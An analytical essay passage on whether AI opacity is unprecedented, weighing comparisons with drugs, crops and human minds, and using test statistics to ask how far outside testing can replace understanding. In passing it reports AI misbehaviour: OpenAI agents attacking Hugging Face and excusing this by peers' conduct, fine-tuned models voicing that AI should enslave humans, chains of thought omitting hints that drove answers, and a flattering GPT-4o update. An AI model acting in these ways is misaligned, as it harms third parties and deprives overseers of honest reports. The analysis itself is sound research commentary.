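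A medicine's dangers can go unnoticed for decades. Around 1980, American researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the brain and liver in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Bayer had been selling aspirin for about 80 years by then, and Vane had explained how it worked nine years earlier, but neither the long use nor the explanation had revealed the danger. Once doctors told parents to stop giving aspirin to sick children, the disease almost disappeared, although nobody was sure how aspirin contributed to it.

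### Thalidomide

The sedative thalidomide shows the danger of relying on too little evidence of this kind. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it in October 1957 and advertised it as remarkably safe, partly because very large doses had not killed laboratory animals. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, although the company had no adequate evidence about its effects on a fetus. By the time Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, thousands of babies had been born with missing or shortened limbs. The worldwide total is usually estimated at over 10,000.

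In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA had refused to approve thalidomide. She thought the company's evidence of safety was inadequate, and she was worried by reports that the drug damaged patients' nerves, so she kept asking for more data. She didn't know that it caused birth defects. Congress responded to the disaster in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug works before they could sell it, but didn't require them to explain how it works.

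In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict rules to keep it away from anyone who was or might become pregnant. Doctors understood how the drug caused birth defects no better than they had in 1957, since Japanese researchers did not identify the protein it binds to until 2010. But doctors could use it far more safely in 1998 because they knew whom it harmed.

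Animal tests had measured whether a dose killed adult rats, but a dose that doesn't may still harm a fetus. Someone who understood the mechanism could have identified the missing test. That is a fair argument for understanding, although researchers could also have found the danger just by testing the drug on suitable pregnant animals.

### Accuracy before explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report* that opaque decisions are already more common in medicine than some ethicists realise. These ethicists had said that doctors would be neglecting their responsibilities if they relied on AI systems that couldn't give reasons for a diagnosis. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete and unreliable, as it often is in medicine, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check that it is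 accurate.

Doctors have good reason to distrust explanations of why a treatment should work, because even a sensible one can mislead them. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them. But when researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, they stopped that part of the trial in 1989 because more than twice as many patients were dying on the drugs as on the placebo.

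London asks for proven accuracy instead of an explanation, which is persuasive for a system that does one job. If a model looks at scans and says whether they show cancer, researchers can find out later which patients had cancer and count the model's mistakes. A hospital that rejected the more accurate system because it was opaque would be letting patients die for the sake of an explanation. His argument is much less helpful for a model that both writes code and manages somebody's email, because "accurate" has no single meaning across those tasks and nobody has a list of correct answers. Developers often can't prove that such a model is accurate or explain how it works.

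### Cabbages and bridges

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also compared AI systems with drugs. He asked how long it would take the makers of something to explain a behaviour that it reliably shows. If an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly, and the same goes for bridges and ordinary software. But if a language model reliably answers "apple", a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work. Byrnes said that many drugs are also hard to explain, as are the results of selective breeding. A breeder who selects cabbages for needing less water may find that the stalks have turned a strange colour and have no idea why.

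In the comments on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, Byrnes said it would be at least a little misleading to tell the public that nobody knows how AI models work, since one could say the same about plant varieties and most drugs. In his own post he had written that opacity alone shouldn't make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

Another commenter, 1a3orn, went further and argued that people are comfortable with many things they can't reduce to a few labelled causes, such as the weather, the turbulence in rocket exhaust and other people's brains. People still fly on planes, and engineers build rockets that go where they are meant to. Engineers can't adjust the exhaust once it has ignited, but they can redesign the rocket so that the exhaust behaves differently. Similarly, 1a3orn argued, developers can steer a model by choosing what to train it on, even if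 they can't usefully edit it afterwards.

This is the best objection in the thread, and 1a3orn backed it with predictions. One was that the first good agents would be models trained on many examples of agents at work. That was a good guess, because companies have since put great effort into training models on such tasks. Training is a powerful way to give a model an ability, but it is less reliable at determining how the model will use it. OpenAI trained its agents to be persistent and skilful at difficult computing tasks, but presumably did not intend them to attack Hugging Face.

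Researchers have also found that training can change behaviour it wasn't aimed at, whereas an engineer who changed a rocket's nozzle wouldn't expect the radio to behave differently. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans.

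The weather is also an odd source of comfort. People are calm about it because forecasters publish predictions every day and anyone can check how often they are right. As one reply pointed out, people also didn't make the weather. Where human activity does change it, people have arguably been too careless.

In reply to the comparison with drugs, another commenter in the thread argued that the danger from a drug is easy to contain because it won't hurt anyone who doesn't take it. An AI system cleverer than the people in charge of it might also resist their attempts to control it, which a new variety of cabbage won't do. The claim about drugs is not entirely true, since antibiotics breed resistant bacteria that infect people who never took them, and the victims of thalidomide did not choose to take it. Still, a model with internet access and a task to finish can't be called harmless in the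 way that a tablet in a bottle can.

Ruthenis made the more general reply that things can be equally hard to explain without being equally safe. Someone who thought AI was ordinary software and learns that it is more like a drug should become somewhat more worried, but shouldn't conclude that it is as safe as the average drug on a pharmacist's shelf, which is there because it passed its trials. Another commenter noted that Byrnes's test, which sorts things by how hard they are to explain, puts engineered biological weapons with the cabbages and computer viruses with the bridges. Judging how dangerous something is therefore requires other facts about it.

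### Genetically modified crops

One commenter thought Byrnes had underestimated how much people already worry about engineered biology. The commenter said many people had objected to genetically modified crops because nobody knew exactly what the changes would do inside the plant. Defenders of the crops partly won them over, without claiming a full understanding, by arguing that farmers had been altering plants by breeding for thousands of years, so experience had already ruled out many of the possible dangers. Byrnes answered that he had meant conventional varieties, which as far as he knew had never caused a public outcry, even though some are less nutritious and a few have been toxic.

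American breeders released the Lenape potato in 1967 for making crisps, and withdrew it about three years later because it contained unusually large amounts of solanine, a natural poison. Breeders have also irradiated seeds for decades to produce random mutations, and have put thousands of the resulting varieties on the market. Shoppers who avoid GM food eat these varieties without concern, even though the breeders, unlike scientists who add a known gene, don't know what the radiation has changed until they check.

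People evidently cared about things such as whether GM food seemed natural and whether they trusted the companies selling it. If ignorance of the mechanism had frightened them, they should have been more worried about irradiated seeds. The appeal to experience had only limited success. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that the GM crops on sale were worse for people's health than conventional ones, but in a Pew survey the same year, 39% of Americans still thought GM foods were worse for health.

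The appeal to experience was also weaker than it sounded. Farmers had spent most of those thousands of years crossing closely related plants, which taught them little about moving a gene from a bacterium into maize. Scientists had to test the new crops to learn about that. Defenders of AI have even less experience to appeal to, because people have been using large language models for only a few years.

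Ruthenis accepted that AI's defenders might answer the black-box message this way, and suggested shaping the message in advance to make that answer harder to give. That might be good campaigning, but a worried reader would do better to hear the answer and judge it.

### Intellectual debt

The cases so far each concern one unexplained thing, but Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, is more worried about what happens when there are many. In a 2019 essay, the basis of his later chapter, he called the gap between discovering that something works and knowing why "intellectual debt". He doesn't think all such debt is bad, and says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it. As with a loan, people get the benefit now and can work out the explanation later, as they eventually did with aspirin.

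Medicine ran up this debt one drug at a time, but Zittrain worries that machine learning produces unexplained answers in every field at once, and that these answers then affect one another. Doctors know this problem from drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. With 1,500 drugs, there are more than 1.1 million possible pairs, too many to test each one in a trial, so doctors discover many of the dangerous combinations when patients taking both drugs fall ill.

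His best-known example doesn't involve AI. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest new copy of an ordinary book about flies was on sale on Amazon for over $1.7 million. Two sellers were setting their prices automatically. One always charged 99.83% of the other's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other always charged 127.059% of the first seller's price, presumably because it didn't own the book and would have to buy a copy if anybody ordered one. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 1.268, so each round of changes raised the prices by nearly 27%. At that rate a $100 book passes $1.7 million after 41 rounds.

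Each seller's pricing rule was simple and sensible on its own. The trouble came from how the two rules interacted, not from ignorance of either one. Understanding the rules didn't prevent the trouble, but it did make it easy to diagnose, because Eisen could work out both rules from a few days of prices. If each seller had used a large model to set its prices, he would have seen the same absurd result but couldn't have said what caused it or whether it would happen again.

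Zittrain also worries that people will forget where they rely on answers they can't explain. He compares machine learning with asbestos, which builders used widely because it worked so well, and which later owners had to find and remove. He proposes that society keep a kind of balance sheet of where it relies on unexplained answers. He also thinks researchers should have access to the data and algorithms behind the important ones, so that they can look for explanations where the stakes are highest, such as in a system that decides who gets medical treatment rather than one that suggests pizza toppings.

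### How much of "unprecedented" is true

Amodei partly concedes the historical point. In a footnote to the same essay, he lists systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes, human evolution and the development of the brain. He says that people sometimes control such systems too. Most of his examples are natural, and none is a product that a company designs and sells. His list does not include drugs, which are a more awkward precedent for his argument.

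His claim is much stronger if it is about machines. Drugs and cabbages came from chemistry or evolution, and people found uses for them. But people chose the parts of engines, bridges and ordinary programs, so they knew what the parts were for. Neural networks are the first important machines whose makers specify every operation and still can't say how the finished machine does its main job, which explains why the news surprises engineers as well as the public.

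Being new doesn't make AI dangerous. It matters more that medicine's substitutes for understanding, such as long experience, worked under favourable conditions that AI lacks. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule today as it did in 1899, so a century of experience with it still applies. Doctors can list its few effects, and it does nothing until somebody swallows it. A company may replace an AI model within months, people use it for tasks that nobody listed beforehand, and as an agent it can take actions that affect people who never chose to use it. No earlier technology that nobody fully understood had all of these features.

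People who are worried about AI should therefore give up the second premise, because aspirin, which was widely used before anyone understood how it worked, is a counterexample. Their case then depends on whether outside evidence can show how safe AI models are, as it eventually did for ether and thalidomide.

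## The comparison with the human mind

People rely on one another's brains more than on any medicine or engine, and nobody can fully explain how the brain works either. The heads of Google and OpenAI have pointed this out to journalists who asked why they release models they don't understand.

### Two interviews

In April 2023, soon after the release of the chatbot Bard, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke to Scott Pelley of the American television programme *60 Minutes*. According to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, Pichai said that people in the field call part of the technology a "black box" because they can't quite tell why a model said something or why it was wrong. Pelley asked how Google could have "turned it loose on society" without fully understanding how it works. Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a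 human mind works either."

Sam Altman gave a similar answer in May 2024, when Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed him by video link at a summit in Geneva. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Thompson reminded him that he had once said he would worry less about AI if researchers could understand what happens in even one neuron. Altman admitted that OpenAI had not solved interpretability. Thompson asked whether this was an argument against releasing more powerful models. Altman replied that "we don't understand what's happening in your brain at a neuron-by-neuron level", yet people can follow rules and explain why they think something. He added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

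Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, called Pichai's reply a "rhetorical sleight of hand". AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* reports that she couldn't see why anyone's understanding of psychology or neurobiology was relevant when Pelley had asked about a company's decision to release a product. In her view, the comparison invited viewers to imagine Bard as something like a person, whom everyone else has to live with or patiently train. She thought this would let Google avoid responsibility or make its product seem more capable than it was.

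Bender is right that Pichai didn't answer the question. Pichai gave a better answer elsewhere in the interview, when he said that Google had launched Bard as a limited experiment and was holding back more advanced versions for further testing. Bender disputed whether Google had tested Bard enough, but that defence is at least about something Google had done.

Her remark about humans is too hasty, though, because companies do send people out among the public without understanding their brains. A taxi firm does this with its drivers, but it checks that they have licences and usually has to pay if one of them injures somebody at work. A company may fairly compare its model with an employee if it also accepts an employer's duties.

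Some of the mystery in the programme may have been avoidable as well. CBS told viewers that one Google program had picked up Bengali without being trained on it. Bender cited Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, who thought that Google most likely had trained the program on Bengali and had an incentive not to find out. A company can search a program's training data, but there is no such record of everything a person has read or heard.

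The comparison with the brain can also be a cause for worry, as it was for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He told CBS News, in an interview about the dangers of AI, that once a model gets really complicated, researchers know no more about what is going on inside it than about what is going on in a person's brain. Pichai and Altman were making the same comparison to reassure people. Whether it can reassure them depends on why they are calm about other people's brains, and whether those reasons apply to models.

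### What people know about one another

A British driving test takes about 40 minutes. That is enough time for an examiner to judge a learner because she already assumes that he would recognise a child in a Halloween costume as a child, doesn't want to die, and will drive next week much as he drove today. She can assume all this without testing it or knowing any neuroscience because she and the learner are both human. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* argues that humans can mostly predict one another because they share human experience, and that AI doesn't share it.

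Models resemble people in some ways because they learned from human writing, and this makes them fairly predictable in ordinary conversation. But they also differ from people in odd ways. GPT-4 could count 30 letters correctly but usually failed at 29, which no person would do. Later in the same interview, Altman told Thompson that it is a mistake to assume models are "human-like in their thinking", and that he tries to think of AI as "an alien intelligence". That seems sensible, but it means the comparison with Thompson's brain offers little reassurance. Google's James Manyika was blunter in the programme with Pichai, saying "There's nobody there" when Bard seems like a person.

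People also have long experience of one another. A hospital can ask a surgeon's former colleagues what she is like, and societies have learned roughly what to guard against from thousands of years of dealing with greed, tiredness and drink. Companies replace AI models so often that people have to keep getting to know new ones. Models do have the advantage that everyone who uses a particular one is dealing with the same weights, so a fault that one user finds is a warning to all the others, whereas a patient can learn little about one surgeon from knowing another.

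The same fact is a disadvantage with respect to power. One person can only be in one place at a time, gets tired, and usually needs other people's help to do anything very harmful. Ten radiologists have partly different blind spots, so a second reading of a scan catches some of the first reader's mistakes, whereas ten copies of a model tend to make the same mistake. The copies may also fail to restrain one another. In the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents justified continuing partly on the grounds that its peers were doing the same, an excuse people also use.

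Some individuals do have a great deal of power, and societies take precautions because they can't fully know what those people are thinking. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had hidden from the airline that a doctor considered him unfit to work. Within days, the European regulator recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times. In that case the difficulty of understanding a human mind was a reason for more precautions, the opposite of how Pichai used it.

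People are also answerable for what they do. A surgeon knows she may lose her licence if she harms a patient through carelessness, whereas a model has no licence or savings to lose. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It*, consumers trust medical AI less than they trust doctors partly because they feel they can't hold it accountable for mistakes in the same way. They can still try to hold the company accountable, so Bender was right to bring the conversation back to Google.

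In one respect, models are much easier to study than people. David Bau, who researches interpretability at Northeastern University, explains in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists can spend five years looking at a handful of neurons, while computer scientists can look at billions of signals in a model within minutes. Researchers can also ask a model the same question twice with one word changed, whereas a person would remember the first version.

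So Altman's phrase "neuron-by-neuron" covers two different difficulties. Neuroscientists can barely observe a living brain in such detail, while AI developers can observe everything in a model but struggle to understand it. The second difficulty may be easier to overcome, and Altman doesn't appear to have given up on it. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on readable neurons.

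### Asking for reasons

Altman also said that people can explain themselves. They do so readily, but psychologists have doubted since at least the 1970s that their explanations are always true.

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review that included some of their own experiments. In one, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested that it had influenced the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

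Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation infer a plausible cause for their choice, using ideas about causes that everyone around them shares, rather than observing the actual cause. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment tended to name the same causes as the participants.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden showed that people will even explain choices they didn't make. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in some trials he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. One man said he liked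 earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness. In 2012 they secretly reversed two of the answers each of 160 people had given to a survey about moral questions, and 69% of the participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often explain their actions correctly when the real cause is obvious and plausible. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately when they speak them aloud during a task than when asked afterwards. Anthropic's researchers have studied both kinds of report in models.

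In a study published in March 2025, researchers asked a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to add 36 and 59. They traced its circuits and found that it used two routes at once. One estimated the total, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the one, and then add the tens. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and had separately learned to do it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did something similar when they gave the accepted reasons for choosing stockings.

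The second study, from April 2025, looked at chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful account should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The accounts that left it out were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the omission wasn't just a matter of brevity. Both models are old now, but it isn't clear that the problem has gone away. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

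Models may have a little access to their own internal workings. In October 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey reported an experiment in which he activated a concept inside Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In the best conditions, it detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, which is too unreliable to depend on.

The Scientific American essay contrasts human drivers, who can explain a decision, with AI systems, which can't. This is out of date for language models, since a chatbot will give an explanation for anything it has done. But a false explanation can sound as convincing as a true one, whether it comes from a chatbot or a person.

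Human explanations are still useful because others can judge them and hold the speaker to them. If a manager says that she rejected an applicant for lacking a certificate, her colleagues can ask whether that is a good reason, whatever really caused the decision. They can also expect her to reject the next applicant who lacks one, and complain if she doesn't. Others can judge a model's reasons too, and a correct proof is correct even if a model wrote it. But a reason that a model gives in one conversation doesn't normally bind it in the next, where it may have no record of what it said. Altman's remark is therefore weaker than it sounds, because an explanation reveals less about the inner cause than most people suppose, and a model's explanation also commits it to less.

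### A stricter standard for machines

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a car without its owner's consent, and the judge sentenced him to six years. The judge had relied partly on a commercial algorithm that rated Loomis as likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't find out how the algorithm had assessed him because the company kept its method secret. The state's supreme court rejected the appeal in 2016.

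Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) begin *The Human Black-Box* with this case and ask why people rarely make the same complaint about judges, who also assess defendants without explaining exactly how. They report three experiments in which participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, and suspect this is because people wrongly feel they already understand the humans.

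To test this, they borrowed the method that Rozenblit and Keil had used for zips and can openers. They recruited about 400 people online for each of three experiments, and asked each participant about either a person or an algorithm. The decision was how likely a defendant was to reoffend, how well an applicant had done in a video interview, or whether an MRI scan showed disease. Half of the participants simply rated their understanding of how the decision-maker did it, from 1 to 7. The other half had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating. These were the averages:

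| Decision | Person, no explanation first | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, no explanation first | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing a job interview | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Reading an MRI scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants thought they understood the judge better than the algorithm, by 1.39 points, but the gap was only 0.19 among those who had to explain the process first. It shrank from 1.52 to 0.33 for the radiologist and from 1.77 to 0.80 for the recruiter. Perhaps participants did understand the recruiter somewhat better than the algorithm, since most adults have been through a job interview and have some idea of what the interviewer was looking for.

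Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion to projection: people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does much the same. In a further experiment with 400 people, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very difficult. When participants tried to explain how a judge makes the decision, their ratings of how well they understood it fell by 1.38 points in the first group and 0.48 in the second. The fall for an algorithm did not differ significantly between the two groups. In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist had a much smaller illusion about radiologists (0.36 points, down from 1.06).

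*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found the same illusion in five experiments with 2,699 participants. In an early version of the first experiment, participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer, explained the process, and then rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor, but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. Feeling that they didn't understand the algorithm also made people less willing to use it.

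Cadario and colleagues then found that a brief explanation could remove much of this reluctance. In one experiment, a simple picture of the process raised people's willingness to use the algorithm from 4.61 to 5.31 on the seven-point scale, about the same as for a doctor. They also ran Google advertisements for a real app that checks moles. When the advertisement said that the algorithm compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles, 6.36% of people who saw it clicked, compared with 3.29% without this information.

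The researchers regard this as good news, because medical AI is often more accurate than doctors and cheaper. It is good news if the app works, but people can't tell from a sentence about shape, size and colour how many cancers the app misses, and a company could put the same sentence in an advertisement for a bad one. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation was available made people feel that they understood an algorithm, which could lead them to rely on it without good reason.

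These experiments also support Pichai and Altman less than they might seem to. Bonezzi and colleagues call human decision-makers "often just as much of a black-box" as algorithms, but a participant who can't explain how a radiologist reads a scan shows only that he doesn't know radiology. Radiologists have textbooks and teach one another what to look for, even though they can't put everything they notice into words. The experiments measured users' ignorance of people and machines, and didn't test how participants would feel about a machine that nobody understood. The algorithm that assessed Loomis wasn't such a machine, since its workings were kept secret for commercial reasons.

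For a program that reads scans, much of the stricter standard looks like bias. London's case for putting accuracy first applies there, and a patient's feeling that he knows how radiologists think doesn't make them more accurate. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from less accurate humans may be bad for society. Emma Young, who writes for the British Psychological Society, thought this was fair but pointed out that they were assuming the algorithms are more accurate. She thought clear evidence of their accuracy in hiring, health care and punishment would do more to convince a sceptical public.

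Holding AI to a higher standard than people is easier to defend when an AI agent acts on its own. An employer who gives a new accountant access to the company's bank account relies partly on her fear of prison and on the limits to what one person can do in a working day. The employer can't rely on either with an agent, so it is reasonable to ask for additional safeguards. A spending limit and a second check on large payments would help more than a simple explanation of how the agent makes decisions, which would mostly reassure the employer.

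People may also demand too little explanation from one another. Loomis could at least object that a company was hiding the formula behind his score, but he would have had no formula to ask for if the judge had formed the same opinion of him from his manner in court.

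## How far testing from outside can replace knowledge of the inside

A driving examiner watches a learner for about 40 minutes, while an AI company can put a model through a million test conversations before releasing it. The third premise of the argument for alarm is that even this much testing can't make up for not knowing how the model works. Whether that is right depends first on how much a clean test record proves, which can be worked out with fairly simple arithmetic.

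### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails in a fixed share of conversations, p, where a failure is anything the testers have decided to count, such as telling a user how to make a poison. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely such a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance, and rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. That rate solves the equation:

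(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. If p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

Medical researchers use the rule of three when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. If 3,000 patients took the drug, the researchers can be 95% confident that the side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000.

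If a hypothetical model gets through a million test conversations without a failure, then by the rule of three it fails at most three times per million conversations. If people have a billion conversations a day with the model, it could still fail 3,000 times a day. To lower that limit to three failures a day, the company would need to run a billion test conversations without a failure, as many as the public has in a day.

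Three per million is only a ceiling, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. Treating the ceiling as the true rate can overstate the risk. For example, when a side effect comes to light only after a drug's trials, regulators tell the company to use the rule to state how common it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

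A clean record is also good evidence only if somebody would have noticed the failures. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Nobody can carefully read a million conversations, so AI companies often have other models grade the results. If the grading model misses half of the failures, the ceiling on the failure rate doubles from three per million to six.

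### Rare failures in cars and aircraft

Engineers faced this problem with self-driving cars before they faced it with language models. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

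That assumes nobody dies, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it was real, the fleet would need to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars matched human drivers on that measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods as well.

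Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since supplied some of the missing evidence. In 2025 its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and reported 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The researchers worked for the company, and it is difficult to estimate how people would have driven on the same streets, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. The result is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's calculation that it would take 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement in injuries, because a much larger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect.

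The same 56.7 million miles are too few to tell us much about deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, that distance would lead to about 0.6 deaths on average, so a fleet only as safe as ordinary drivers would have a 54% chance of covering it without a death.

Aircraft designers set themselves the harder task of building some critical systems that would fail less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten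 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

Language models have an advantage over flight software because testing them can go faster than real use. Flight software handles around ten inputs a second, so testing an hour of flight normally takes an hour. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 1.3. An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model at once and test a year's worth of one user's conversations in an afternoon.

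Faster testing doesn't remove every doubt. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short article looking back at their earlier paper, that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main worry then was whether engineers could trust the simulation and the program that judged the results. They also complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can prove software to be, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They had set no such limit, because it depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

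The third premise is therefore too strong. A company can find out from outside how often its model gets a contract summary wrong, because these errors are common enough to count. But testing is a poor substitute for understanding when a failure is so harmful that it must almost never happen. According to Amodei, this is why businesses don't use AI for many financial and safety-critical jobs where a few mistakes could do great harm.

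### Where strong confidence comes from

Many engineers do trust products more than their test records alone would justify. Littlewood and Strigini explained how this can be rational, using a Bayesian calculation, which combines what an observer believed before a test with what the test showed. They began with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some time, t₀, without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

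t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 must have that confidence before the test begins, because the test adds almost none.

In most engineering, there are good grounds for that belief. Designers work from a well-tested theory, keep the design simple, and change only a little at a time from a version with a good record. They can also make a part stronger than it needs to be. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30, so one severe test covers many mild ones. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software often doesn't behave this way, because it can work on one input and fail on another that looks almost the same. Language models have the same weakness.

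Knowing how a machine works lets engineers learn a lot from a short test, as an inspector does when he looks at a car's brakes. Without that knowledge, they learn only about the cases they tried and whatever they can infer from them statistically. This is the best reason for wanting to know how a machine works even if it has passed its tests.

A company's record of safe releases gives only limited confidence in its next model. Littlewood and Strigini used an old formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), for the probability that a method will succeed again after n successes in n attempts, if nothing else is known about it. By this formula, an AI company that had released five models, all safe, could claim a 6/7 probability that the next would be safe, which leaves a 14% chance that it would not. Even this estimate assumes that the next model resembles the last five, but companies mostly advertise how their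 new models differ from earlier ones.

### When the test isn't like the real thing

The rule of three is valid only if people use the system much as the testers did, the system doesn't change after testing, and it behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. All three conditions can fail for AI models.

A company can make its tests more like real use by drawing them from people's conversations with earlier models. This works well for familiar requests, but people give new models new tasks. Ordinary software has this problem too. Littlewood and Strigini remarked that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

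Self-driving cars have encountered situations that their developers hadn't prepared for. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles by then, presumably without encountering anything quite like it.

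Unlike the two pedestrians, some users of AI models are trying to cause a failure, and they don't choose their requests at random. A failure that occurs once in a billion ordinary conversations may be easy to produce for somebody who tries 1,000 variations of a forbidden request and then posts the successful one online. Companies sensibly hire people to attack their models before release, but the rule of three doesn't apply to the results, because whether these testers find a failure depends on their skill as well as on how often they try.

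Test results also go out of date when the company changes the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began flattering users and praising bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The update had done well in standard tests and a small trial with users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery.

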